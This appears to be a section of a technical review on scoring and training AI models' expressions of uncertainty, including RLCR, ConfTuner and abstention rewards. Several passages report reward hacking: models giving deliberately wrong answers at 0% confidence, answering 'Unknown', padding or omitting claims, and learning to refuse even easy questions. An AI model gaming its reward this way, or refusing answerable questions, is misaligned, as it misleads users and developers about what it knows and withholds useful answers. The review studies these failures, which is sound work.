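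The value of resolution depends on what the reader will do with the answers. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) points out that every decision under uncertainty creates its own proper scoring rule, in which the score is the loss from acting on the forecast. Suppose that checking an answer takes a reader one minute and relying on a wrong one loses four. With "certainly" on all 100 answers, this reader checks none and loses 120 minutes. With "probably" on all of them, the reader checks everything, which takes 100 minutes. With the mixed wording, the reader checks the 50 doubtful answers and relies on five wrong ones, for a total of 70 minutes. If relying on a wrong answer loses 20 minutes instead, the reader should check everything under either hedged wording, so the mixed wording saves no time over "probably".

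The 2026 paper proves that good calibration under the Brier score carries over to every other proper rule with bounded scores, but a good ranking on resolution may not. It describes two perfectly calibrated forecasters, one of whom does at least as well as the other under the Brier score but worse under another proper rule. A developer who trains on one rule can therefore expect calibrated hedges to serve all readers, but the way the model sorts its answers may suit some readers better than others.

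### From words to probabilities

All of this assumes readers agree on what the words mean. In March 1951, American intelligence agencies reported that an attack on Yugoslavia "should be considered a serious possibility". In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent recalls telling the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff that he had meant odds of about 65 to 35. The chairman had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

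Kent, who worked on these estimates at the CIA, proposed a fixed scale:

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 |
| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 |

An earlier version had eleven phrases, but Kent and a colleague decided that the evidence could rarely support such fine distinctions. Other analysts, whom Kent called the "poets", objected to even five. They argued that many readers would miss the intended precision, and Kent conceded that they had a point.

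In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark asked 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers to put numbers on 41 expressions. Only 16 met Wark's standard for consensus, which was that at least 70% of people chose a number within 10 points of the most common answer. "Probably" met it, with 90% of analysts close to 75%. "Might" and "possibly" did not, although 50% was the most common answer for both. Policy officers consistently gave lower numbers than analysts, so the people who read the reports took them to be less confident than the writers intended.

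The phrases with the least agreement are among those that assistants use most freely. Disagreement also has a direct cost under the Brier score. If readers take the same phrase in different ways, their average score is

(average reading − q)² + variance of the readings + q(1 − q)

where q is the share of answers with that phrase that are right. Suppose half of the answers with "might" are right, but half of the readers take the word to mean 20% and the others 80%, like the extremes among Kent's colleagues. The average reading is a perfect 50%, but the score is 0.34 instead of 0.25. Readers who ignored the answer and assumed a 50% chance would do better.

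*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reports that earlier studies found language models assign roughly the same numbers to hedging phrases as people do, but that belief about the statement being hedged distorts a model's reading far more than a person's. When a model is used to score hedges, a judge model that can identify the right answer may read "probably" as 85% in front of a true claim and 55% in front of a false one. The assistant's wording would then appear to separate right answers from wrong ones, even though the difference came entirely from the judge.

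Tao, Dong and colleagues tried to limit this by asking the judge how likely the speaker thought the statement was, given the hedging words. Llama 4 Maverick then ranked phrases sensibly, with "almost certain" well above "unlikely". But the Brier score depends on the exact probabilities, which can be wrong even when the ranking is sensible.

How a writer expresses uncertainty also varies with context. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues cite 2025 work by Jackson and colleagues in which models were less likely to explain a probability when the scenario was severe or the user sounded anxious. An evaluator who learns what a model's phrases mean in calm conversations may therefore misjudge them when the stakes are higher.

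### Learning the meanings from data

Newer methods estimate the meaning of a whole sentence instead of looking up one phrase. Tao, Yeh and colleagues had four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, write 40,000 uncertain answers to factual questions. Five people rated the confidence of each of 10,000 of these answers from 0 to 100. The researchers trained a small model on such ratings. Its typical error was about 7 points, compared with about 14 for GPT-5 when asked for a number directly and 17 for GPT-5 with the decisiveness prompt from Yona and colleagues' 2024 paper. The small model also costs almost nothing to run, which matters because a developer may need to score millions of sentences during training.

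The 7-point error probably understates how much readers differ, because the researchers discarded ratings that fell more than one standard deviation from the average for the intended level of confidence. This left 12,762 of the 50,000 ratings, and the test used only the 1,622 sentences that still had at least three ratings. Some of the discarded ratings were careless, such as a confidence of 100 for a refusal to answer, but others may have come from people who understood the phrase differently.

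Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, keep that disagreement among readers by describing each hedge with a spread of readings, including the average and how closely readers agree. To build a list of hedges, they had a model insert each phrase into statements that nobody could verify, so that beliefs about the statement would matter less. Three small language models then rated the results. To express a given level of confidence, the system finds hedges with a similar spread and asks another model to rewrite the answer with them. The rewritten answers were better calibrated, but the same three models acted as the readers, so the test doesn't show how well people would understand the hedges.

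The paper also introduces a score called Faithfulness Divergence, which measures how much readers should be surprised to learn whether an answer is correct, and gives that surprise more weight if they agreed on how confident the answer sounded. In one comparison, wrong answers scored an average of 2.93 when they sounded confident and readers agreed on this, and 0.49 when readers disagreed, although the answers in the second group also sounded less confident. Lower scores are better, so a model trained on this score might learn to choose phrases that people understand differently.

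The score isn't proper either. For phrases on which readers agree closely, the expected penalty works out at about

q(1 − p) / 2p + (1 − q)p / 2(1 − p)

where p is the average reading and q is the model's belief. A model that is 90% sure expects a penalty of 0.50 if it uses a phrase that readers take as 90%, and only 0.30 if it uses one that they take as 75%. Yeh and colleagues use the score to compare answers and don't train on it. As a reward, however, it would favour the very thing that a proper rule is supposed to prevent, expressing more doubt than the model has.

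### A fixed dictionary or the reader's forecast

The simplest way to score hedges is to fix their meanings in advance. In *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Gorur (2024) took a table from a survey of how people understand hedging phrases. They used it to turn a model's confidence into words for its training examples, and later to turn the trained model's words back into numbers for the Brier score. Eikema and colleagues likewise chose nine phrases from a review of psychological studies, from "impossible" for confidence of up to 10% to "certain" for confidence above 90%.

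A dictionary takes little compute and gives the same result every time. But if developers use the same dictionary to choose the hedges and to score them, the test measures only whether the model follows the dictionary. If the dictionary defines "possible" as 50%, a model could write the word whenever it was 50% sure and get an excellent score, even if readers understood it in very different ways.

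Dictionaries can also make a proper rule improper. Mitchell and Ferro studied forecasters who must choose a range, such as 10–20%, and whose Brier score uses the middle of that range. They prove that this score is proper only if all the ranges have the same width. Kent's ranges have different widths. A forecaster who is 85% sure should say "probable", which covers 63% to 87%, but would get a better expected score by saying "almost certain", because 85% is closer to the middle of that range (93%) than to the middle of "probable" (75%). A developer can avoid this by putting each boundary halfway between the numbers assigned to neighbouring words, or by using the corrected scores that Mitchell and Ferro derive for unequal ranges.

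The alternative is to leave the words alone and score what readers conclude from them. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, propose a test in three steps:

1. An assistant writes a text, such as a clinical note about a patient.
2. A reader uses the text to answer a related question, such as what illness the patient has, by giving each possible answer a probability.
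3. A proper scoring rule compares these probabilities with the truth.

Band and colleagues use the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the right answer, which is also a proper score. If the note leads a doctor to give the right diagnosis 60%, the score is ln 0.6, or −0.51. If it leads the doctor to give that diagnosis only 1%, the score is −4.6, so a note that confidently misleads its reader scores very badly. They also trained a model on this score, using language models in place of human readers.

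This method needs no list of hedges. It accounts for context, phrases that modify each other and vague claims that contain no hedge, because all of these affect the reader's forecast. A routine disclaimer improves the score only if it moves forecasts in the right direction. However, the result holds only for particular readers and questions. Doctors and patients, for example, may draw different conclusions from the same note. Band and colleagues therefore define a model's calibration with respect to a reader. If that reader is a language model that could already answer the question, its forecast may be good even when the assistant writes badly.

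For training, a dictionary probably suits short factual answers, where one phrase covers one claim. Chaudhry and colleagues report that their method works particularly well on such answers. Longer texts need a method closer to the reader's forecast, ideally with regular checks with human readers.

### What remains hard to score

A long answer makes many claims, and the way an evaluator combines their scores creates new incentives. Suppose ten claims have an average Brier score of 0.17. Adding ten obvious ones, such as "Paris is in France", lowers the average to 0.085, so averaging rewards padding. If the evaluator sums the scores instead, every uncertain claim raises the total. An assistant could then do best by omitting whatever it was unsure of, as the image-captioning model did when its judge punished false claims more than missing ones.

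Band and colleagues fix the questions in advance, which deals with both padding and omission. Padding doesn't improve the score if no question covers it. Omission leaves the reader to guess. On a yes-or-no question, a reader with no idea scores 0.25, which is worse than the 0.21 they could expect from a well-calibrated "probably". But someone has to choose the questions, and an assistant isn't penalized for omitting a fact that none of them covers.

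Claims in the same text can also be wrong together. Suppose an assistant writes ten facts about a scientist and is 80% sure that it hasn't confused her with someone of the same name. Putting "probably" before each fact would express the right probability. A single condition, "if this is the Anna Berg who worked in Oslo", would be more useful, because the reader could settle all ten facts with one check. Scoring each claim separately would give both versions the same score.

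Some qualifications don't correspond to a probability, such as "on these benchmarks" in "this method is faster on these benchmarks." The fairest test of such a phrase is still how it changes a reader's belief in a broader claim, for instance that the method will also be faster on a company's own data. But scoring that belief requires someone to run the method on that data.

Kent wanted to reserve "possible" for a related case, in which the evidence doesn't support any odds. He thought the word could then alert readers to something they should prepare for, unless the writer had used it so often for unimportant things that they paid it less attention. A scoring rule needs a number, so it can't represent this use. Wark's survey had the same difficulty. Kent took "possible" to cover everything from 10% to 90%, which Wark's method would have recorded as 50%, the same as a coin toss.

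Finally, many questions have no answer that anyone can check. Historians may never agree on why an empire fell, and a forecast about 2050 will stay open for decades. A developer can ask raters to decide, but the proof then applies to their verdicts instead of the truth. As with the break-even formula, raters who overlook mistakes encourage overconfidence. If they accept half of the wrong answers from an assistant that is right 70% of the time, it gets its best expected score by stating 85% confidence. Raters who reject sound but unfamiliar answers would push it towards unwarranted doubt.

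## Training methods that reward informative uncertainty

A proper scoring rule gives a model a reason to state its confidence honestly, but during training a model can change its answers as well as its confidence. This makes the Brier score risky as the only reward, because whenever a model isn't certain of its answer, it can score better by giving a deliberately wrong one with 0% confidence. A model that is 70% sure of its answer and says so has an expected penalty of 0.21. If it instead gives an answer that is certain to be wrong and states 0% confidence, the penalty is 0, the same as for a right answer stated with full confidence.

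*Beyond Binary Rewards* removes this incentive by adding a point for a right answer. Its method is called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, and the reward is

x − (p − x)²

where x is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and p is the confidence the model states. If the answer has a probability q of being right, the expected reward is

q − (p − q)² − q(1 − q) = q² − (p − q)²

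The term (p − q)² is zero when the model states its true chance of being right, so a model that does so earns q². Since q² rises with q, the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. A deliberately wrong answer earns 0, less than any answer with some chance of being right.

Not every proper score works in place of the Brier score, because the penalties need an upper limit. The logarithmic score has none, since a wrong answer stated with 100% confidence costs an infinite amount. With one point for a right answer, a deliberate mistake still beats an honest attempt whenever the model is less than about 65% sure. The table gives the expected reward for stating the true chance:

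| Chance that the answer is right | Brier score alone | One point plus Brier score | One point plus log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (deliberate mistake) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 60% | −0.24 | 0.36 | −0.07 |
| 90% | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

### Deliberate mistakes in practice

Small models do learn to exploit these rewards. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, trained copies of Qwen 2.5 3B that differed only in the reward. The test questions came from two mathematics collections, BigMath and DeepMath, and from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. For the HotpotQA results below, the researchers had removed two source paragraphs from each question at random. The copies answered these shares of the questions correctly:

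| Reward | BigMath, easy | DeepMath, easy | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 95% | 53% | 63% | 21% |
| Correctness and Brier score (RLCR) | 95% | 51% | 63% | 20% |
| Correctness and double Brier score | 95% | 0% | 53% | 10% |
| Correctness and log score | 94% | 0% | 20% | 2% |
| Brier score only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Doubling the Brier penalty changes the expected reward from q² to q(2q − 1), which is negative when q is below 50%. The model stayed as accurate on easy BigMath problems, where it was nearly always right, but lost half its accuracy on hard HotpotQA questions, where it was usually wrong. On DeepMath, it also got problems wrong that it could have solved. By the end of training, it sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

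These runs meet the conditions for a reward hack more fully than the studies of captions, papers and counselling did. The copies differed only in their reward, and the empty answers scored better than honest attempts while giving readers nothing. The behaviour is closer to abstaining than to adding an unneeded "probably", but it shows that a reward meant to encourage honest uncertainty can produce uninformative uncertainty. A calibration test wouldn't catch it, because a model that is always wrong and always gives 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated.

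The log score can work if it has less weight. When Tan and colleagues reduced its weight to about 0.19, a deliberate mistake brought a higher expected reward only when an answer had almost no chance of being right, and accuracy stayed normal. *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes another remedy. Adding the log score to RLCR's single reward often led to very low confidence and refusals to answer. The researchers then applied it only to the part of the text that states the confidence, so that it no longer influenced the answer. This worked well, although accuracy improved more slowly than with the Brier score.

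A scoring rule with sound incentives can still produce a less accurate model. Tan and colleagues also tried a mixture of the Brier and log scores, which they proved never favours a deliberate mistake. On easy DeepMath problems, the model trained with it got 33% right, compared with 53% for the copy trained on correctness alone.

### How much RLCR teaches a model about its errors

The original RLCR experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. A third of the questions came with both of the paragraphs needed to answer them, a third with one and a third with neither. The model reasoned about the question, answered, analysed its uncertainty and gave a number for its confidence. In the table, the calibration gap is the average distance between stated confidence and accuracy:

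| | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, trained on correctness | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| HotpotQA, trained with RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Six other datasets, before training | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Six other datasets, trained on correctness | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Six other datasets, trained with RLCR | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

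The model trained on correctness alone had a Brier score of 0.37, equal to its error rate, which is the score a model gets by claiming certainty every time. Its confidence was therefore almost uninformative. RLCR reduced the score to 0.21, but a model with the same accuracy that said "62%" after every answer would already score about 0.235, so most of the improvement could have come from a uniform hedge. The AUROC of 0.69 shows that the model also learned to separate right answers from wrong ones, though far from perfectly. It may have done this partly by detecting that a paragraph was missing, which a user who had read the paragraphs could also notice.

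On mathematics problems, RLCR raised the AUROC from 0.47 to 0.67 with almost no loss of accuracy. When the model was first fine-tuned on 500 examples with uncertainty analyses written by DeepSeek-R1, the AUROC reached 0.78, but accuracy on other subjects fell to 43.8%, below the 47.8% the model had before any training. A separate model trained only to predict errors also reached 0.78 on the mathematics problems, but it did worse than RLCR on other subjects and required running two models.

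The reward matters more than the instruction to analyse uncertainty. When the researchers asked the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty, its calibration gap on HotpotQA shrank only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its gap was 0.09, and it wrote less than half as much text.

On unfamiliar subjects, the RLCR model was still badly overconfident, with a gap of 0.21. Its confidence scores were also inconsistent with each other. If a model gives several incompatible answers to a question over repeated attempts, its confidence in them should total no more than 100%. The totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA but often higher on other datasets.

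### Training only the statement of confidence

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, avoid the problem of deliberate mistakes by training the confidence and leaving the answer alone. The model answers a question, and then writes "Confidence:" followed by a number from 0 to 100. Before it picks the number, it assigns a probability to each of the 101 possibilities. The training loss averages the Brier score over them:

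loss = sum of (probability of writing i) × (x − i/100)²

Li and colleagues prove that the expected loss is lowest when the model always writes the number closest to its true chance of being right. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. Always writing 70 gives an expected loss of 0.21. If the model is instead equally likely to write 60 or 80, its average loss is 0.10 when the answer is right and 0.50 (half of 0.36 plus half of 0.64) when it is wrong, which gives an expected loss of 0.22.

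ConfTuner's loss adjusts all 101 probabilities after every question, whereas reinforcement learning would have to try one number at a time. This makes training quick: it took only 2,000 questions from HotpotQA and four minutes on four graphics processors. Because the loss is applied after the model has written its answer, it doesn't reward choosing a worse answer, although changing the network's weights could still affect later answers.

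The researchers tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on HotpotQA and four other datasets:

| Model | Calibration gap, before | Calibration gap, after | AUROC, before | AUROC, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Ministral | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.52 | 0.68 |

As with RLCR, calibration improved more than the ability to pick out errors. The gains were also uneven. On StrategyQA, a set of questions that require implicit reasoning steps, Ministral's AUROC stayed at about 0.51, no better than guessing.

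The training carried over from numbers to words, which is the most relevant result for hedging. Li and colleagues asked the trained Llama model to express its uncertainty without giving it a scale. It wrote phrases such as "I'm fairly certain, but there's a chance I could be mistaken", which GPT-4o converted into percentages. These had an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.62 for the untrained model. This was as good as the AUROC when the trained model gave its confidence as a number. As with other judges, GPT-4o's own knowledge of the answers may have inflated the score for the phrases.

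ConfTuner is hard for a model to game through its answers, but the model can still easily earn a partly good score by expressing the same uncertainty about every answer. This is true of any method that uses the Brier score, so developers need to track AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones, as well as the calibration gap.

### Hedges that match a model's own samples

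The methods above need to know which answers are right. Eikema and colleagues need only the model and a list of questions, because they train hedges to match how consistently the model answers. Their method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, builds its training examples as follows:

1. The model answers each question ten times.
2. For each answer, a second model estimates the confidence from how many of the other nine contradict it.
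3. A table turns the confidence into a phrase, such as "possible" for 40–55%.
4. Another language model works the phrase into the answer.
5. The researchers fine-tune the original model on the hedged answers.

All ten answers go into the training set. If a model names one director eight times and another twice, the training set contains both names in those proportions, each with its own hedge. The model should therefore learn to hedge without changing how often it gives each answer.

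On PopQA, a set of questions about lesser-known people and works, the method raised the faithfulness score (cMFG) of OLMo2, a 13-billion-parameter model, from 0.52 to 0.78. Asking the model to express its uncertainty, without this training, raised the score only to 0.58. The trained model scored 0.76 and 0.77 on two other sets of questions without further training. Accuracy fell slightly, from 23.6% to 21.9% on PopQA and from 44.7% to 41.4% on one of the other sets.

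A score of 0.78 is only slightly better than the 0.75 a model can get by always sounding half sure. But this model used the whole range of phrases, from "impossible" (34% of answers) to "certain" (2%). By a rough calculation, assigning the same mix of phrases to answers at random would score about 0.63, so the hedges did follow the model's confidence.

The answers were least faithful when their wording was strong. "Very likely" appeared in 7.5% of all answers, but in 26.6% of the answers that were less faithful than the untrained model's. Some of the wording was also odd. Asked who directed *Two of Us*, the model replied that it was "unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director", which is faithful but doesn't help a user who wants a name.

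Since the model only imitates examples, it has no score to exploit during training. If a developer used faithfulness as a reward, a model could score well by giving the same answer every time and sounding certain, whether or not the answer was true. Even without such a reward, Eikema and colleagues warn that a model that is confident in a wrong answer will still state it confidently after training with their method.

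### Rewarding what a reader concludes

All three methods deal mainly with short answers. Band and colleagues' reader-forecast method applies to whole paragraphs. It needs two stages of training because trial and error can't reinforce hedging in a model that never hedges.

In the first stage, Llama 2 7B writes many paragraphs on the same topic, and a stronger model summarizes them into one. If 90% of the paragraphs name one band as the answer and 5% name another, the summary gives the two bands matching confidence levels. Llama then learns to write such summaries directly. In the second stage, Llama writes new paragraphs, and a reader model uses them to forecast the answers to related trivia questions. The reward is the log score of those forecasts.

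To save time, the researchers trained two small models to stand in for the reader. One lists the candidate answers mentioned in the paragraph, and the other gives each a probability. These probabilities don't necessarily add up to 100%, which the writer could exploit. A paragraph that led the models to give 100% to each of two rival answers would get the best possible score whenever either was right. The researchers therefore subtract a penalty proportional to the distance between the sum and 100%. For two answers at 100% each, the penalty is more than one point, whereas an honest split of 50% each loses only 0.69 points.

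Readers made better-calibrated forecasts with the trained model than with a version of Llama trained directly for factual accuracy, and the trained model was at least as accurate. This held for human readers, whom the researchers told to ignore what they already knew. With simulated readers, the benefit carried over to science and biomedical questions, and to biographies, where a model checked each claim.

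Band and colleagues also checked that the model hadn't settled on one level of confidence. The forecasts covered a wide range, and higher confidence went with higher accuracy.

The model's biography of the racing-car designer Rory Byrne shows the limits of the method. The model expressed 75% confidence that Byrne had been chief designer for teams "like Ferrari and McLaren", and wrote that it was uncertain whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland. He was born in South Africa, so neither option was correct. The model also wrote that Byrne's work had a profound impact on Formula 1, which is too vague to check. The researchers suspect that less precise claims explain why even the first-stage model was more accurate than the one trained for factual accuracy.

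### Rewarding "I don't know"

Reinforced Hesitation trains a model to abstain instead of hedging. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) give the model 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues propose the same scoring for tests. The model should answer only when its confidence is above λ/(1 + λ), which is 50% when λ is 1 and 91% when λ is 10.

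The researchers trained a separate copy of a small model for each penalty. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the results for Qwen3.5-4B were roughly:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | 0% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6% |
| 10 | 63% | 2.8% | 34% |

A penalty of 1 nearly halved the errors while losing one right answer in 100, so the model was good at identifying its weak answers. Compared with the model trained without a penalty, the model trained with a penalty of 10 lost about three right answers for each error it avoided. The withheld answers would therefore have been right about 75% of the time, which is consistent with the 91% threshold, but a reader might well prefer to see them with a hedge. Accuracy on the questions the model answered rose from 88.6% to 95.8%.

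Whether a model abstained also depended partly on chance. On logic puzzles, the researchers asked a model trained with a penalty of 1 the same question again whenever it abstained, up to 64 times. The share of puzzles it got right rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, though errors rose too. Asking a series of models, from the most cautious to the least, took fewer attempts (2.2 on average) and yielded correct answers to 88.1% of the puzzles.

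Telling a model about the penalty did much less. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions while getting more than 10% wrong. They hadn't received this training, so the test doesn't show whether the training would work on models of that size. Gemini 4 Argon's low guessing rate shows that newer models can abstain far more often, but not which training method was responsible.

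Training one model to adjust to any penalty in its prompt also worked poorly. Its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across the separately trained copies. A developer would therefore have to choose a penalty in advance, although the right penalty for a medical question may be wrong for homework.

### How a penalty can silence a model

With a penalty of 20, the model trained on logic puzzles stopped answering altogether. With a penalty of 10, it abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles around step 80 of training, but on only 10% by step 300. Under the rule, a model should keep answering puzzles it can reliably solve, so the penalty alone doesn't explain why this model abstained on the easy ones.

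Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, offer an explanation. They show mathematically that training can lead a model to refuse everything under three conditions:

- Answering every question would lose points on average.
- The model's decisions to answer different questions are linked, so that learning to abstain on hard ones also makes it abstain on easy ones.
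- Abstention is one of the responses the model can choose during training.

Once the model has almost stopped answering, it has little chance of recovering, because it rarely earns the points available for easy questions. The strength of this feedback is proportional to the probability of answering times the probability of abstaining. The product is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers once in 1,000 times, so learning becomes 250 times weaker. The penalty for moving away from the starting model should pull the model back towards answering, but this pull shrinks by the same factor. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from below zero towards zero, so the model appears to be improving.

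The researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with 500 questions that it got right at least 94% of the time when forced to answer. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering them fell from 100% to less than 1%. In a comparison run without the reward signal from questions the model usually got wrong, the probability stayed at 100%, so losses on hard questions had caused the model to stop answering easy ones. A larger, 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed by step 10, then recovered after more than 6,000 steps, though the researchers ran this test only once.

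The training mixtures were designed so that a model would gain nothing by answering every question, and the model had to choose with its first word whether to answer or refuse. Che and colleagues note that earlier projects with a penalty of 1 reduced errors without a collapse, probably because their models were right often enough. The logic-puzzle results fit this explanation, since a model that answered everything would have lost an average of 2.36 points per puzzle with a penalty of 20.

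Some training algorithms also change the penalty without the developer noticing. Standard GRPO rescales the rewards for the responses to a question by their standard deviation. Suppose that seven of eight responses abstain and one is wrong. After rescaling, the wrong answer counts as −2.65 whether the penalty was 1 or 10. When answers are rare, every penalty therefore acts like a penalty of 1, and the confidence threshold for answering moves to 50%. Mohamadi and colleagues used a variant without this rescaling.

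Che and colleagues recommend training the model to answer every question and state its confidence, then hiding answers whose confidence is below a chosen threshold when the model is in use. The threshold can change from one user to the next without new training. Their reward resembles RLCR's but gives two points for a right answer instead of one. The extra point matters on hard questions. Under RLCR the expected reward is q², where q is the chance of a right answer, so raising that chance from 0% to 10% gains only 0.01 points. With two points for a right answer, it gains 0.11. The 7-billion-parameter model trained this way gave answers above the threshold on 98% of questions, with 94% accuracy. The researchers read its confidence from its internal numbers, so the result doesn't show that the model would express that confidence in words.

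### Long answers

In long answers, a model's confidence may be too unreliable to base a reward on. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) measured how well confidence separates correct facts from incorrect ones. For many models, the AUROC for single facts was between 0.45 and 0.7, although confidence in whole lines of text was more informative. A model could therefore learn to hedge a line appropriately without knowing which fact in it is doubtful.

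Researchers are now training models to express confidence in individual sentences and claims. Tan and colleagues describe a 2026 method that attaches a confidence score to every sentence and rewards it with the log score. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) has the model break its answer into separate claims during its reasoning and give each one a probability. Training first aligns these probabilities with the facts, then works on the quality of the answer, and the model can leave out low-confidence claims. This order makes sense because a model that filtered its claims before its confidence was reliable would discard true ones. But leaving claims out brings back the problem of omission, and readers can't see what the model removed.

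### Comparing the methods

The measures differ too much for a ranking, but the results can be set side by side:

| Method | Separating right from wrong | Accuracy | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader forecasts | Confidence varies and follows accuracy | As good or better | Science questions and biographies |
| RLCR | AUROC 0.69 on HotpotQA | Down 0.9 points | AUROC 0.68 on six other datasets, but overconfident |
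| ConfTuner | Average AUROC 0.67–0.69 | Loss ignores the choice of answer | Other datasets, and from numbers to words |
| Faithful Uncertainty Tuning | Tracks the model's consistency, not the truth | Down 0.4–3.3 points | Two other sets of questions |
| Reinforced Hesitation | 95.8% of given answers right at a penalty of 10 | Many right answers withheld | From one set of medical questions to another |

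All of these methods can make expressions of uncertainty more informative, but none makes them reliable enough to identify most errors without many false alarms. The trained models had at most 13 billion parameters, probably far fewer than leading assistants have. Larger models might be better at predicting their own errors, but they might also find loopholes faster. *Beyond Binary Rewards* warns that deliberate mistakes under a pure calibration reward are a particular risk in larger models.

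Penalties on the number of hedges, like the one in *ClaimDiff-RL*, are much easier to apply because they don't require knowing which claims are true. They suit a model whose hedges are mostly empty, but they also penalize warranted hedges. The previous section's assistant sorted its answers into "almost certainly" and "might", for a Brier score of 0.17. If a penalty led it to state half of the "might" answers as certain, the score would rise to about 0.23, worse than saying "probably" every time. A developer could combine a light penalty with a reward for accurate confidence, so that the model benefits from a hedge only when it makes the stated confidence more accurate.

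Later preference training could undo much of the benefit. The results above come from models tested right after their uncertainty training, but a developer might then train the model on raters' preferences. Suppose the reward model deducts 0.2 points for any hedge, and the other settings match the first section's example. An assistant that had hedged 80% of its wrong answers and 23% of its right ones would then hedge about 35% and 4%, respectively. A hedge would be a stronger warning, since about 80% of hedged answers would be wrong, but the assistant would leave 19 or 20 of its 30 errors unmarked instead of 6.

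Developers can reduce the risk that preference training undoes uncertainty training by correcting the reward model's bias against hedges or by training for uncertainty last. ConfTuner and Faithful Uncertainty Tuning suit the second approach because both started from instruction-tuned models. Yeh and colleagues instead rewrite the hedges after the model has answered, which avoids retraining the model but requires recalibrating the system whenever the model changes. To find out how much of the uncertainty training survives, a developer could measure the AUROC of a model's hedges, run the usual preference training, and measure it again on the same questions.
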